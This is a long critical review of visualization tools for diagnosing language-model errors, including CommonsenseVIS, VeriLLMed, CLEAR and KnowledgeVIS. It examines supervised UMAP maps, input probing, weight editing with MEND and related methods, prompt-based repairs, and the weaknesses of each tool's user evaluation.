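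### Maps that already know which answers are wrong

CommonsenseVIS can also give UMAP the correctness or relation labels and ask it to separate the groups. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, mentions the use of labels only as a possible extension. In the version that Zhang, Ding and Jin describe, a link between points with different labels keeps only a fraction of its weight, while a link between points with the same label is unchanged:

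$$w_{ij}^{\text{sup}} = w_{ij}\,e^{-f}, \qquad f = \frac{2.5}{1-\alpha}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the labels matter. At $\alpha = 0.5$, $e^{-f}$ is about 0.007. If two nearly identical questions have a link of 0.9 in each direction but the model gets only one right, the link falls to about 0.006. If the model gets two less similar questions wrong, their link of 0.3 stays at 0.3, so the map will tend to put them closer together than the nearly identical pair.

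UMAP used the labels to separate the red and green dots on this map, so their separation isn't evidence that the model fails on a particular kind of question. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) notes that separating classes can conflict with preserving the structure of the data, and *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) makes a similar criticism of many supervised methods.

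The size of the effect also depends on the setting. *Curvature Augmented Manifold Embedding and Learning* (2024), which proposes a rival method, found that UMAP's map changed abruptly as the label weight changed. Even a label weight of zero didn't reproduce the map made without labels. When the labels are categories, this follows from the formula, because at $\alpha = 0$ a link between points with different labels still loses about 92% of its weight.

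One expert's use of CommonsenseVIS illustrates the risk. While studying location questions, he chose the map separated by correctness and noticed a large cluster of green dots, which this setting is designed to produce. He then switched to the map separated by relation and saw a well-formed cluster in each of the two plots. The clusters appeared to align, and he took this as evidence that the model had learned the relation. But this map uses the relation labels to group location questions together, regardless of what the model has learned.

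The alignment may not mean much either. UMAP's measure of fit depends only on the distances between dots, so a rotated or mirrored plot fits equally well. If CommonsenseVIS arranges questions and answers separately, two clusters could appear in the same corner by chance. Participants complained that rotation made the plots hard to match, which suggests that the tool does arrange them separately.

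A map made without correctness labels is more informative than one made with them. If wrong answers still cluster, the model probably fails on questions that it represents in similar ways. A developer who wants to use the map made with labels could shuffle the labels and redraw it. If the colours separate just as well, the original separation isn't informative.

### Other ways to form groups

At the group level, a tool has to sort hundreds of errors into a few groups that a developer can describe. Clusters are unnamed, so the user has to work out what the questions in each one share. Grouping by relation gives each group a name, but some relations, such as AtLocation, are too broad. Three other tools form groups differently.

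*M2Lens* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) examines models that judge the sentiment of video clips from a speaker's words, voice and face. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNLPVis, which organises much of the analysis around words. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to criticise another's answers and then lists the recurring criticisms.

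| Tool | What the examples in a group share | How the user learns what the group is |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseVIS, clusters | Similar word embeddings | Reads frequent words and examples |
| CommonsenseVIS, bars | A relation label from the dataset | Reads the relation's name |
| VeriLLMed | Errors that lead to the same concept, or should have led to it | Reads the concepts and a generated summary |
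| M2Lens | A frequent combination of influential features | Reads the combination |
| DeepNLPVis | A word, or a word used in similar contexts | Reads the word and its contexts |
| CLEAR | A criticism from a language model | Reads the name of the issue |

M2Lens starts with SHAP scores for the words, sounds and facial movements in each clip. It sorts these features into sets, such as adjectives or pitch, and looks for combinations that are often influential. A table lists these combinations, called templates, with their frequency, influence and errors. In one case, an expert selected clips in which language had pushed the model towards a negative judgement and the errors were large. The template with the largest errors combined pronouns and particles, and when the expert opened it, they found 21 clips in which "not" was influential.

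Clicking on "not" highlighted it on a t-SNE map of words, near "isn't" and "wouldn't" in a region of large errors. The expert then read the clips and found that the model treated both words in phrases such as "not bad" as negative. He concluded that it couldn't handle negation well. This description is more precise than an unnamed cluster, and a developer could test it on new clips. But he started from clips with large errors, so he would also need to know how often the model was right about clips containing "not".

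Templates can describe only features that the designers defined and that the model often relied on. A lack of templates can still be a useful clue. When another expert found no language templates for a second model, he checked individual clips and saw that words such as "fantastic" and "excellent" had little influence.

An early version of M2Lens used a flow diagram for its overall summary. An expert wanted to know which source of information dominated and how often, so a later version used a tree with small charts at each node. The three experts interviewed about the system needed about 20 minutes to learn it, and two found its view of single clips rather complex. Its glyphs for faces and sounds can also overlap when there are many clips.

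DeepNLPVis links views of the whole corpus, single samples and single words. Its design drew on a survey with 38 usable responses from students and developers, a broader group than the specialists who shaped CommonsenseVIS or VeriLLMed. More than 80% thought it important to examine overall performance, and over 70% thought it important to find key samples and words. For each layer, the tool estimates how much information about each word reaches the prediction, so it needs access to the model's internals.

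The corpus view opens with a table showing which classes the model confuses. After the user picks two, a map plots their samples with the model's prediction score on the vertical axis and a one-dimensional t-SNE projection on the horizontal. Vertical distance therefore has a definite meaning, which avoids some of the problems with ordinary maps. Crosses mark the errors, and influential words appear beside the samples. For a single sample, a flow diagram shows each word as a line through the layers and bundles the lines of words that form a phrase.

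An expert examining a model trained on film reviews noticed that it treated "dvd" as a strongly negative word. The word appeared in 39 negative training samples and 14 positive ones, and the flow diagram for one misclassified positive review showed it contributing to the error. Grouping by word made it easy to connect this error to the imbalance in the data. The expert removed "dvd" and one other word from the training data, corrected two labels and trained the model further, which fixed eight errors. These errors appear to have been on the training data, so fixing them is only weak evidence that the model improved.

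Grouping by word works less well when the problem is how concepts relate. In the air-conditioning question, "watch" and "game" are ordinary words that appear in many questions, and neither is misleading in itself. The flow diagram can reveal some connections between words, but it gets cluttered for texts with hundreds of words. The five experts who used DeepNLPVis took 25.5 minutes on average to become familiar with it.

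### Lists of issues written by a language model

CLEAR uses a language model as a judge, rather than attribution scores or a knowledge graph. The judge gives each answer a score and a written criticism, with or without a reference answer. In one version, a language model then shortens the criticisms, looks for recurring issues in up to 150 of them, merges duplicate issues and matches each criticism to the final list. This takes about two further model calls per criticism. A dashboard shows how common each issue is and lets the user combine issues, exclude them or filter by score. It also compares the selected answers with the full set and links each issue to individual examples.

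For Mixtral 8x7B on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, one of CLEAR's lists included calculation errors (13.2% of answers) and misunderstood problems (11.8%). These labels are much easier to read than a cluster or a glyph, but they describe the judge's criticisms, so the list will be wrong if the judge misses a subtle error or objects to a good answer. CLEAR also doesn't identify causes. An error labelled "inaccurate information" could result from missing knowledge, a failed document search or poor reasoning.

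The frequencies depend heavily on how the tool is set up. On TechQA, a set of technical support questions, GPT-4o was the judge and, with a general prompt, found no issues in 51.9% of Mixtral's answers. With a prompt tailored to the task, the figure fell to 18.5%. Changing the method that turned the criticisms into a list reduced it further, to as little as 4.5%. A developer can use the list to decide what to read, but shouldn't treat its percentages as error rates.

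Yehudai and colleagues tested CLEAR with 12 AI practitioners and researchers. (Their breakdown adds up to only 11, with seven application developers, three business analysts and one model developer.) After an introduction and step-by-step instructions, the participants explored results from GSM8K, TechQA and DelucionQA, another question-answering dataset. They answered multiple-choice and open questions and rated the tool from 1 to 5 on usefulness, trust and how it compared with their current methods.

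| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could reveal issues they would have overlooked | 4.33 |
| Saves time | 4.25 |
| Better than existing practices | 4.25 |
| Identifies common failures at scale | 4.16 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.83 |
| Would take action, or consider it, based on the output | 74% |
| Currently inspect errors by hand | 75% |

The 74% doesn't match a whole number of people out of either 11 or 12. Participants valued the automatic detection and the visual interface, mainly for surface-level analysis. Some found the issue descriptions vague or couldn't tell which errors were most serious. They asked for severity ratings, clearer categories, automatic summaries and better highlighting in the text of the criticisms.

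The study had no comparison group, and the participants didn't have to find a known weakness. Their ratings are evidence that people like receiving a list of named issues, but Yehudai and colleagues didn't check whether the participants' conclusions about the models were correct.

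## Testing a suspected weakness and trying to repair it

A cluster of wrong answers leads a developer to suspect a weakness in the model. To test this, the developer has to state the suspicion precisely enough to predict how changing an input will affect the output, then make that change and run the model again. Finally, the developer checks the result on examples that played no part in forming the suspicion.

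"The model chooses 'movie theatre' because someone is watching something" is a better hypothesis than "The model doesn't understand films", which predicts very little. If the first is correct, replacing "the game" with "the news" will leave the answer unchanged, and replacing "watches the game" with "cooks dinner" will change it.

### Two cases in CommonsenseVIS

Users of CommonsenseVIS can reword a question or its answer options in the instance view and rerun the model. Two experts did this to test what they had seen in the charts.

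In the global view, the first had selected the outliers among the questions about causes, which the model almost always got wrong. He then opened one of their clusters in the subset view and kept only the wrong answers. The words that most often influenced the model included "happiness", "exhaustion" and "boredom", so he suspected that the model hadn't learned what causes emotions.

Most of these questions were already short. He simplified one until it asked almost directly about the link between "releasing built-up energy" and the correct answer, "wonderful", but the model still chose "exhaustion".

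This edit makes it unlikely that extra words in the original question had distracted the model. But the model may have learned that releasing energy feels good and still associate it more strongly with being tired. The question may also be flawed, since releasing a lot of energy does tire people out. The expert could have tested this by replacing "exhaustion" with a clearly wrong option. If the model then chose "wonderful", the original error more likely came from having two plausible answers than from a missing fact.

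He had also looked only at wrong answers, in a region he had picked because nearly all the answers in it were wrong. Emotion words might be just as common in the questions about causes that the model answered correctly. A fairer test would have compared the model's accuracy on all the questions about causes of emotions with its accuracy on questions about other causes.

The second expert edited the air-conditioning question several times, changing the text around the word "watches" to mention things such as television or live shows, but the model kept choosing "movie theatre". He also found questions where the model chose an answer about films despite details such as clapping audiences or curtains drawing back.

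His edits suggest that the problem isn't specific to the phrase "the game". They don't show that "watch" is responsible, because Wang and colleagues describe changes to what the man watches and no edit that removes the watching. "Air conditioning" might be enough to produce the same answer. Three further edits would help to separate the explanations:

| Edit | If the answer stays "movie theatre" | If the answer changes to "house" |
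|---|---|---|
| Replace "watches the game" with "cooks dinner" | The error doesn't depend on "watch" | "Watch" may contribute, or cooking may be a stronger clue |
| Remove "air conditioning" | The rest of the question is enough to cause the error | "Air conditioning" contributes |
| Add that the man is at home | The model fails to use even an explicit clue | The model can use a clue if it is explicit |

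Even a full set of edits to one question can't show how often the problem occurs. The edits also need a baseline, because some models keep the same answer after most small edits. Such a model would have kept "movie theatre" whatever the reason for its original choice. Making similar edits to questions the model answers correctly would show whether it behaves this way. Users who choose edits by hand can also easily stop as soon as one supports their suspicion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that probing can mislead users, and suggest cross-checking it with other explanation methods and larger evaluations.

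A developer could write new questions in pairs, where changing one detail changes the correct answer. In one version the man watches a newly released film, and in the other he watches the game. A model that ignores this detail gives the same answer to both, so it cannot get both right. The developer also needs pairs about other subjects. If the model fails 30 of 40 pairs about films and 28 of 40 about other subjects, the weakness isn't specific to films.

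Searching the existing dataset is quicker, but the samples may be small. The accuracies of 90.00% and 88.89% on the "office" and "room" questions could come from as few as 9 correct answers out of 10 and 8 out of 9. A model with a true accuracy of 71% would get at least 9 out of 10 right about 17% of the time.

### Families of prompts

*KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) presents a more systematic way to probe a model. The tool works with BERT and similar models, which learn by predicting hidden words in a sentence. The user writes a template with a blank for the model to fill, and a list of subjects to insert elsewhere in the sentence. In one of the paper's examples, BERT gives "better" a probability of 0.296 as the missing word in "One effect of exercising is feeling _". An expert who suspected a weakness with emotions could use the same template with 20 different causes, whereas the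 CommonsenseVIS user had to edit questions one at a time.

For each version of the sentence, the tool retrieves the most probable words and groups them using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. It measures the similarity of two words $a$ and $b$ with the Wu-Palmer formula:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2\,d(c)}{d(a) + d(b)}$$

Here $c$ is the most specific category that contains both words, and $d$ is depth in the hierarchy. If the words are at depths 8 and 10 and the shared category is at depth 6, their similarity is 12/18, or 0.67. The tool clusters similar words and labels each cluster with the most specific category that covers all its members. A heat map, linked word lists and a scatter plot then show which predictions the prompts share.

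The labels make a long list of predictions easier to scan, but the categories can be too broad for the question being studied. "Happiness" and "exhaustion" are both states, so a cluster labelled "state" could hide the difference the expert on emotions was investigating. The hierarchy also groups words by the kind of thing they name, regardless of whether they are correct in the sentence.

Coscia and Endert demonstrated the tool with 289 prompts made from 15 sentences and 114 subjects. One set of prompts tested models trained on scientific text. When the sentence contained "therapeutic anticoagulation", PubMedBERT predicted words such as "ideal" and "standard". With "anticoagulation therapy", which means much the same, it predicted "costly" and "complex". If rewording a subject changes the predictions this much, a difference between two subjects may reflect their wording. A developer should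 measure how much predictions vary between paraphrases before interpreting a difference between subjects.

Six academic researchers and engineers in natural language processing evaluated the tool. After a short demonstration they explored it freely, and Coscia and Endert interviewed them before and after. One tested sentences of the form "The [subject] ate the _" and found that the models predicted foods in the right grammatical form, but predicted meat for both cows and wolves. This is a good use of a template because comparing the two subjects exposes the error.

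Another participant tried different fruits in "A [subject] a day keeps the _ away". Common Western fruits produced words such as "gospel" and "wine", whereas durians produced "demons" and "plagues". Because BERT and DistilBERT gave similar results, he suspected that the models had seen too few training examples about durians, rather than that the way they were trained was the cause. But DistilBERT's developers trained it to imitate BERT, so their similar results are weak evidence about the cause. A third participant warned that the scatter plot made possibly spurious correlations more noticeable, and suggested requiring a minimum number of prompts.

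The evaluation shows that specialists can use families of prompts to form specific, testable suspicions. However, it didn't compare KnowledgeVIS with another tool, and the participants didn't confirm their explanations with further experiments. KnowledgeVIS is also hard to apply to a model such as GPT-5-mini, which writes whole responses and doesn't provide a ranked list of words for a blank. Users can still adapt the templates by turning them into questions and counting the answers, much as developers do with CheckList, a method for testing language models on sets of similar examples.

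### Editing the model

After probing the model, both CommonsenseVIS users bookmarked wrong answers and tried to correct them by changing the model's weights. The system makes these changes with MEND, a method that Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. The simplest alternative is to train the model further on the corrected example, but it often overfits when given only one. It may still get a reworded question wrong, and its answers to unrelated questions may change.

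MEND trains small editor networks that turn an ordinary training step into a more targeted one. For a weight matrix $W$ and a single input vector, the gradient (the direction in which training would change the weights) is the product of two vectors. One is the layer's input, $u$, and the other, $\delta$, describes how the error depends on the layer's output. The editor converts these into adjusted vectors $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$, and the edit is

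$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^{\top}$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned step size. This keeps the editor small. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but the two vectors have only 2,000 between them. For a sentence, MEND adds up the changes from all its tokens.

Mitchell and colleagues set three aims for an edit. If the new answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" is Boris Johnson, the edited model should give that answer (reliability). It should give the same answer to "Who is the UK PM?" (generality), and its answer about which team Lionel Messi plays for should stay the same (locality). They train the editor to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

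$$L_e = -\log p_{\theta'}(y'_e \mid x'_e), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\bigr)$$

$$L = c_e L_e + L_{loc}$$

The parameters are $\theta$ before the edit and $\theta'$ after it. $L_e$ is low when the edited model gives a high probability to the new answer $y'_e$ for a related question $x'_e$. It falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. $L_{loc}$ measures how far the edit changes the model's output probabilities for an unrelated question. Mitchell and colleagues set the weight $c_e$ to 0.1. (Wang and colleagues print a minus sign before the first term, which would reward failed edits. This is presumably a misprint, since they built on MEND's official code.)

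For CommonsenseVIS, Wang and colleagues trained the editor on CommonsenseQA questions, with one of the five options chosen at random as the new answer. The editor therefore learned to make the model give any requested answer, true or false. A successful edit isn't evidence for the expert's diagnosis, because the edit should work equally well whether the model lacked a fact, ignored a clue or faced a badly written question.

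They generated related questions by translating the originals into German and back, and by replacing, inserting or deleting words at random. Random deletions could be a problem for commonsense questions. If a deletion removes "the game" from the air-conditioning question, the correct answer may no longer be "house", but the editor still learns to produce "house". This may teach the editor to ignore the context that the expert wanted the model to use.

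In both cases the tool reported 100% success on the edited questions. Overall accuracy fell from 71.01% to 70.93% after the edits about emotions, and to 70.84% after the edits about films. Those are net losses of one and two correct answers out of 1,221 questions.

The net figures may understate the damage. The experts chose the questions to edit from those the model had answered wrongly among the same 1,221. If the accuracy figures include these questions and an expert's edits corrected ten of them, a net loss of one correct answer means that at least eleven other questions went from right to wrong. Wang and colleagues don't state how many questions the experts edited or whether the totals include them. Counting changed answers outside the edited set would measure locality much better.

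They also don't report the edited model's accuracy on new questions about emotions or films, so the 100% success shows only that the edits were reliable. Testing generality requires reworded questions, and the experts wanted more than that because they hoped to correct an area of knowledge. An edit can also spread too far. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, a model edited to give Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico also gave him as the vice president. After the edits about films, a developer should check questions whose correct answer is "movie theatre".

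### Side effects of editing

Editing gets harder as the number of corrections grows. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests on a small question-answering model, MEND's success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits. Accuracy on other questions fell by 1.2 percentage points, equivalent to about 15 questions in a set of 1,221. UnifiedQA made about 354 errors on CommonsenseQA, so a developer couldn't expect to fix them all this way.

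Repeated editing is worse. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared MEND with newer editing methods and with SCR, a retrieval method. SCR stores new facts as text and gives the model the relevant ones with each question, so its weights never change. The table shows how often a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave the new answer:

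| Method | Original question, one edit | Rewording, one edit | Original question, many edits in sequence | Rewording, many edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 36% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 24% | 46% | 35% |
| SCR | 85% | 84% | 90% | 90% |

After ten edits with MEND, the model's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks was zero. AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge, left reasoning almost unchanged after 100 edits. But the edited model was poor at using the new facts to answer related questions.

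Ren and colleagues suggest that edits cause damage because a model's internal representations vary much less in some directions than in others. A change of 0.01 is small in a direction where values are typically around 1, but ten times the usual size where they are around 0.001. Several methods generally gave worse results when the relative change was larger. Ren and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis and say editing may still work under carefully limited conditions.

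The CommonsenseVIS edits may have met such conditions. Both cases appear to start from the original model, since they have the same accuracy before editing. Developers therefore can't use the small losses to predict what would happen to a model edited every week.

A high success rate can also be misleading. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods that locate the relevant part of a model and then edit it, though not MEND. In one example, the edit changes an actress's mother tongue from French to English, and the edited Llama-3-8B model must complete a sentence about what her mother tongue is not, so "English" would be wrong. On one dataset of such edits, a method called MEMIT produced the new answer for 98.2% of ordinary prompts, but also for 69.4% of the negated ones. On another dataset, the figure for negated prompts was only 6.2%.

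Liu and colleagues also asked a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether the edited statements were true. On the first dataset, MEMIT's edits succeeded 93.4% of the time, but the edited model answered correctly for only 37.3% of the statements. The edits often seem to have linked a new word to a name without changing what the model treats as fact. A similar test for the air-conditioning question would replace "the game" with a new film and check whether the edited model still answers "house".

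The results for newer methods are mixed. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that thousands of simultaneous edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit substantially reduced performance in mathematics, sentiment analysis and inference. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), an edited Llama3-8B model's performance on XSTest, a safety benchmark, stayed stable until about 5,000 edits and then declined sharply. Its losses were larger on questions that needed factual knowledge and reading comprehension. The method in *FisherEdit* (2026) kept performance stable on six general tasks, including coding and science questions, while AlphaEdit's fell on two of them. The harm therefore depends heavily on the method, the number of edits and the test, so a developer can't assume that stable performance on one benchmark will hold on others.

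*MedKIT* (2026) found that editing a medical model's weights with MEMIT or AlphaEdit affected related facts and reduced the model's general abilities. Retrieval and examples in the prompt had negligible side effects of this kind because they don't change the weights. They are also the only two of these four methods available to a developer who uses GPT-5-mini through an API.

### Two prompt repairs in VeriLLMed

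The experts using VeriLLMed added worked examples to the prompt. The first expert had found that the model often left out fever when it wrongly diagnosed an infection. The correct diagnosis in these cases was more often an immune or allergic inflammatory disease, or a problem with a particular organ. Abdominal pain and headache showed a similar pattern.

He concluded that the model wasn't combining these general symptoms with other findings that would rule out an infection. To test this, he chose examples from outside the analysed cases. Each had general symptoms, answer options that included infections or inflammatory diseases, and a correct diagnosis that wasn't an infection. With these examples in the prompt, GPT-5-mini correctly answered all eight cases he had linked to the pattern, and overall accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.3%.

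The second expert had noticed that the model linked itching to skin diseases when the reference paths led to autoimmune diseases or chronic problems in other organs. He added examples in which itching or a similar symptom had one of these less obvious causes. The model then answered the matching cases correctly, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.5%.

If the analysed set is all 530 questions, the gains are about 15 and 21 questions. Only eight of the 15 belonged to the pattern the expert had diagnosed. The diagnosis doesn't explain the other seven, which are a net figure. The weakness may be broader than he thought, but worked examples can also help a model with any kind of question, for instance by prompting it to evaluate the options more thoroughly.

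A comparison prompt with the same number of examples, of similar length and difficulty but about unrelated conditions, would help to separate these explanations. If it raises accuracy just as much, the content of the fever examples made no difference. The experts could also have run a partial comparison by trying each other's examples. Their accounts of the model's weaknesses would be more convincing if the fever examples corrected the fever cases but not the itching cases, and the itching examples did the opposite. The unrelated prompt would still be needed, because both sets of examples teach the model to look beyond the obvious diagnosis.

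Repeated runs are necessary because the model's answers to the same prompt can vary. Suppose that for 100 of the questions, GPT-5-mini has an even chance of answering each one correctly. The difference in score between two runs with the same prompt would then have a standard deviation of about seven questions. That variation could easily explain the seven extra corrections, but is less likely to explain the full gain of 15. The eight fever cases were also chosen from questions the model got wrong in the first run. If it had an even chance on each of them, rerunning the original prompt would correct about four. Xiang and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each new prompt, and describe the second as the result of "this run".

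Developers should also count the answers that got worse. A gain of 15 could come from 15 corrections and no new errors, or from 40 corrections and 25 new errors. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, 40 or more of those 65 changes would still be corrections about 4% of the time. New errors also matter clinically. Every fever example had a diagnosis other than infection, so the model might just have learned to avoid diagnosing infection, and would then miss some real cases. Measuring accuracy on fever cases where infection is the correct diagnosis would show whether this happened.

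Each expert found the pattern and measured the improvement on the same set of questions, so a test on held-out questions is needed. The examples added to the prompt came from outside that set, so they did not give away the answers, but they were still chosen in response to errors in it. Xiang and colleagues state that the two cases are "not controlled effectiveness studies", and the experts who carried them out had helped to design the system.

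If the developer split the 530 questions in half before the analysis, the unseen half would contain only about four cases like the eight that the first expert identified. A useful test would need several dozen new questions with general symptoms and a diagnosis other than infection, and a similar number where infection is the correct diagnosis. The developer could then run the original prompt, the unrelated examples and the fever examples several times each on both groups.

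## What the systems' own evaluations show

The cases about emotions, films, fever and itching each follow one expert through one analysis. Both teams also ran larger studies, in which ten people tried CommonsenseVIS and six tried VeriLLMed. The teams mostly collected opinions, but the CommonsenseVIS team also logged what people did.

### Ten people using CommonsenseVIS

Wang and colleagues recruited, by email and word of mouth, ten postgraduate students and alumni of a local university's computer science department. They were 20 to 30 years old and had at least two years' experience developing and evaluating language models. None had used the system before or helped to design it. Each received $13.

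The sessions lasted about an hour. After a 20-minute tutorial, participants explored the system freely for 15 minutes, then spent 20 minutes on five tasks while thinking aloud:

1. Get an overview of the model's performance on different concepts and relations.
2. Choose a relation and assess how well the model has learned it.
3. Find a cluster of questions with large or small errors.
4. Summarise the model's behaviour on that cluster.
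5. Explore single questions and infer whether the model has learned the commonsense knowledge they need.

These tasks have no answer key, and nobody repeated them with a different tool. The emotion and film cases come from two of these sessions, so the analysts in both were newcomers to the system. At the end, participants rated a series of statements from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
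|---|---|---|
| The system helps me identify the commonsense knowledge in the data | 4.70 | 0.67 |
| It relates performance to concepts and relations | 4.60 | 0.70 |
| It helps me infer the model's implicit reasoning | 4.40 | 0.70 |
| I am confident in my findings | 4.40 | 0.70 |
| The instance view helps me diagnose whether the model uses proper information | 4.80 | 0.42 |
| The global view helps me infer how the model has learned relations | 4.40 | 1.26 |
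| The system is easy to learn | 3.80 | 0.79 |
| I will use it in future | 4.50 | 0.85 |

The confidence rating is the hardest to interpret because Wang and colleagues didn't check the participants' conclusions on new questions. The average of 4.40 from ten participants could reflect sound analysis or just persuasive displays, and a larger sample wouldn't settle which. The think-aloud sessions probably contain dozens of specific conclusions about the same model. Testing each one on new questions would have shown how often confident participants were right.

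Participants rated the instance view highest and considered it closest to the traditional way of analysing a model. They disagreed more about whether the global view reveals how the model learns relations. The ten whole-number ratings on that question had a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.26, which is possible only if at least one person gave a 1 or a 2. Two participants said that colouring the dots by correctness helped when they were unsure how well the questions and answers lined up, which means they used accuracy to judge something the alignment was supposed to show.

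### Where the time went

The system recorded clicks, selections and other interactions in each view:

| View | Average interactions | Average time | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 59.63 | 468 seconds | 62.68% |
| Subset | 22.50 | 67 seconds | 9% |
| Instance | 33.38 | 212 seconds | 28% |

(Ten people can't average 59.63 interactions, because the total would not be a whole number. All three averages fit eight people, so two sets of logs may be missing.)

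Wang and colleagues interpret the long time participants spent in the global view as a sign of interest in the overview. It could also mean that the scatter plots, which participants sometimes struggled to match, take a long time to interpret. The logs are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The minute participants spent in the subset view matters more, because the view's comparison with ConceptNet distinguishes CommonsenseVIS from an ordinary tool for browsing errors. Participants gave the view the lowest score for ease of understanding, 3.20, and mostly used it for a quick look at the clusters. One called the concepts and connecting lines "a bit messy" and asked for a simpler design showing only the most important information. Once they were familiar with the view, participants rated it 4.20 for comparing the model with ConceptNet, but judging from the logs, they based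 this rating on very little use.

Participants also had doubts about ConceptNet itself. One pointed out that the retrieved relations may not match the reasoning a question needs, and another found some of the extracted concepts generic or uninformative. A third wanted to add other knowledge graphs, such as ATOMIC.

Participants' observations about the model were mostly suspicions. In one question, a person who avoids leafy greens needs another way to obtain minerals. The answer is "multivitamin", but the model chose "ore", and the highlights fell on "minerals" and "obtained". Participants thought the model had ignored the person and the greens. Two also noticed that it often relied on words such as "what" and "at". They suggested testing this by turning questions into statements or using altered versions, but the study did not run these tests.

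The faults they found in the benchmark are more certain, because anyone can check them by reading the question. Some questions had several plausible answers. Others had typos that made them meaningless, such as one that asks what a person "with a what" can do, where "what" should be "watch". A developer who counts wrong answers to these questions as model errors could try to repair knowledge the model already has. Finding these faults is useful, though someone reading the wrong answers in a spreadsheet would probably have found them too.

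### Six interviews about VeriLLMed

Xiang and colleagues interviewed six people who had not helped design the system: two associate professors, two doctoral students, a computer science student and a senior undergraduate. All had experience with AI research, most of them with medical models, but the paper doesn't describe any of them as a clinician. Each one-hour online session had a 15-minute introduction, 10 minutes of free exploration, 20 minutes for five tasks, 5 minutes to organise observations and a 10-minute interview. The paper reports the participants' opinions of the system but not how well they did the tasks.

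Most of the six users normally debugged models by reading wrong answers and the model's reasoning, and a few also used scripts based on language models. All six said VeriLLMed fitted their way of debugging better. They singled out the error-flow diagram most often, because it shows the model's mistakes beside the reference reasoning. Two said the system reduced repetitive inspection and made debugging more efficient, but Xiang and colleagues report no timings to confirm this.

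Participants also compared VeriLLMed with their existing practice from memory. GPT-5-mini answered about 98 of the 530 questions wrongly, few enough for a developer to give them all to a language model and ask for recurring patterns. VeriLLMed would need to beat this alternative, and some participants were already using something like it.

The criticisms were fairly mild. One participant had trouble finding a concept when the path view was crowded, and another wanted a fuller tutorial for new users. Three wanted the knowledge graph to cover more, such as anatomy and surgical procedures. Two said developers would find some of the medical terms hard to interpret. This difficulty matters because the system is meant to let people without medical training judge a model's reasoning. A participant who can't interpret the terms can't tell whether the graph's version of the reasoning is correct, so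 agreement among the six doesn't validate the medical conclusions, which doctors would have to review separately.

The fever and itching cases have a different weakness, which is that both analysts had helped design the system. After the analysts finished, Xiang and colleagues went over the patterns with them to confirm the interpretation. This guards against misreporting what the analysts meant, but it doesn't independently check whether they were right.

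### Liking a display and understanding it

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA, the web application that adds written explanations to charts of a model's components, with eighteen undergraduate computer science students. Most had novice or intermediate knowledge of language models. Each student used three pages. One shows attribution scores as a heatmap, another places the user's prompt on a three-dimensional map of task types, and the third traces how internal features contribute to an answer.

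Students gave the attribution page significantly lower ratings than the other two. The heatmap's median score for ease of use was 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study, while the map received a perfect median of 5 for clarity. (Eidt and Feldhus used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which assumes that different people rated each page. The Friedman test is the usual choice when the same people rate all of them.)

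Eidt and Feldhus conclude that users clearly preferred interactive displays to static ones. In the interviews, students praised the map and a tool for exploring parts of the network, but found heatmaps confusing. However, these displays also differ in content, and Eidt and Feldhus elsewhere describe the heatmap as interactive. The students may have found a map of tasks easier to grasp than a grid of scores. Isolating the effect of interactivity would have required comparing static and interactive versions of the same analysis.

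Unlike the other two, ELIA's evaluation tests comprehension, with three multiple-choice questions per page. Novices scored 0.95 on average, intermediate users 0.98 and experts 1.00. Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the system reduced barriers for people with little experience. But easy questions would produce the same scores, and there was no comparison group without the written explanations. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which is not statistically significant, but with 18 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Students also often relied on the facilitator for context, which a developer working alone wouldn't have.

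The written explanations also contained errors, with 23 of 204 statements about attribution scores failing an automated check against the underlying data. A student could find the page clear and such a statement plausible, and still come away with a false belief about the scores.

A controlled study of data maps shows that readers can badly misinterpret a map even when it is clear. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 35 multiple-choice questions to university students from computing, business, biomedicine and related fields, and analysed 44 sets of responses. Some questions tested whether students could read a scatter plot. Others tested their knowledge of two projection methods, t-SNE and principal component analysis (PCA), which maps data along the directions in which it varies most. The rest asked them to draw conclusions from plots made with these methods.

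| Type of question | PCA | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a scatter plot (the same questions for both) | 97% | 97% |
| Knowledge of the method | 68% | 71% |
| Drawing conclusions from the plot | 58% | 57% |

Guessing would give 25%. One t-SNE question asked what students could tell about the distance between two wine samples from their positions on the map. It tested whether they would wrongly read distances on the map as distances in the data. The VeriLLMed analyst made this kind of inference when he treated the gap between itching and skin diseases as evidence of bias.

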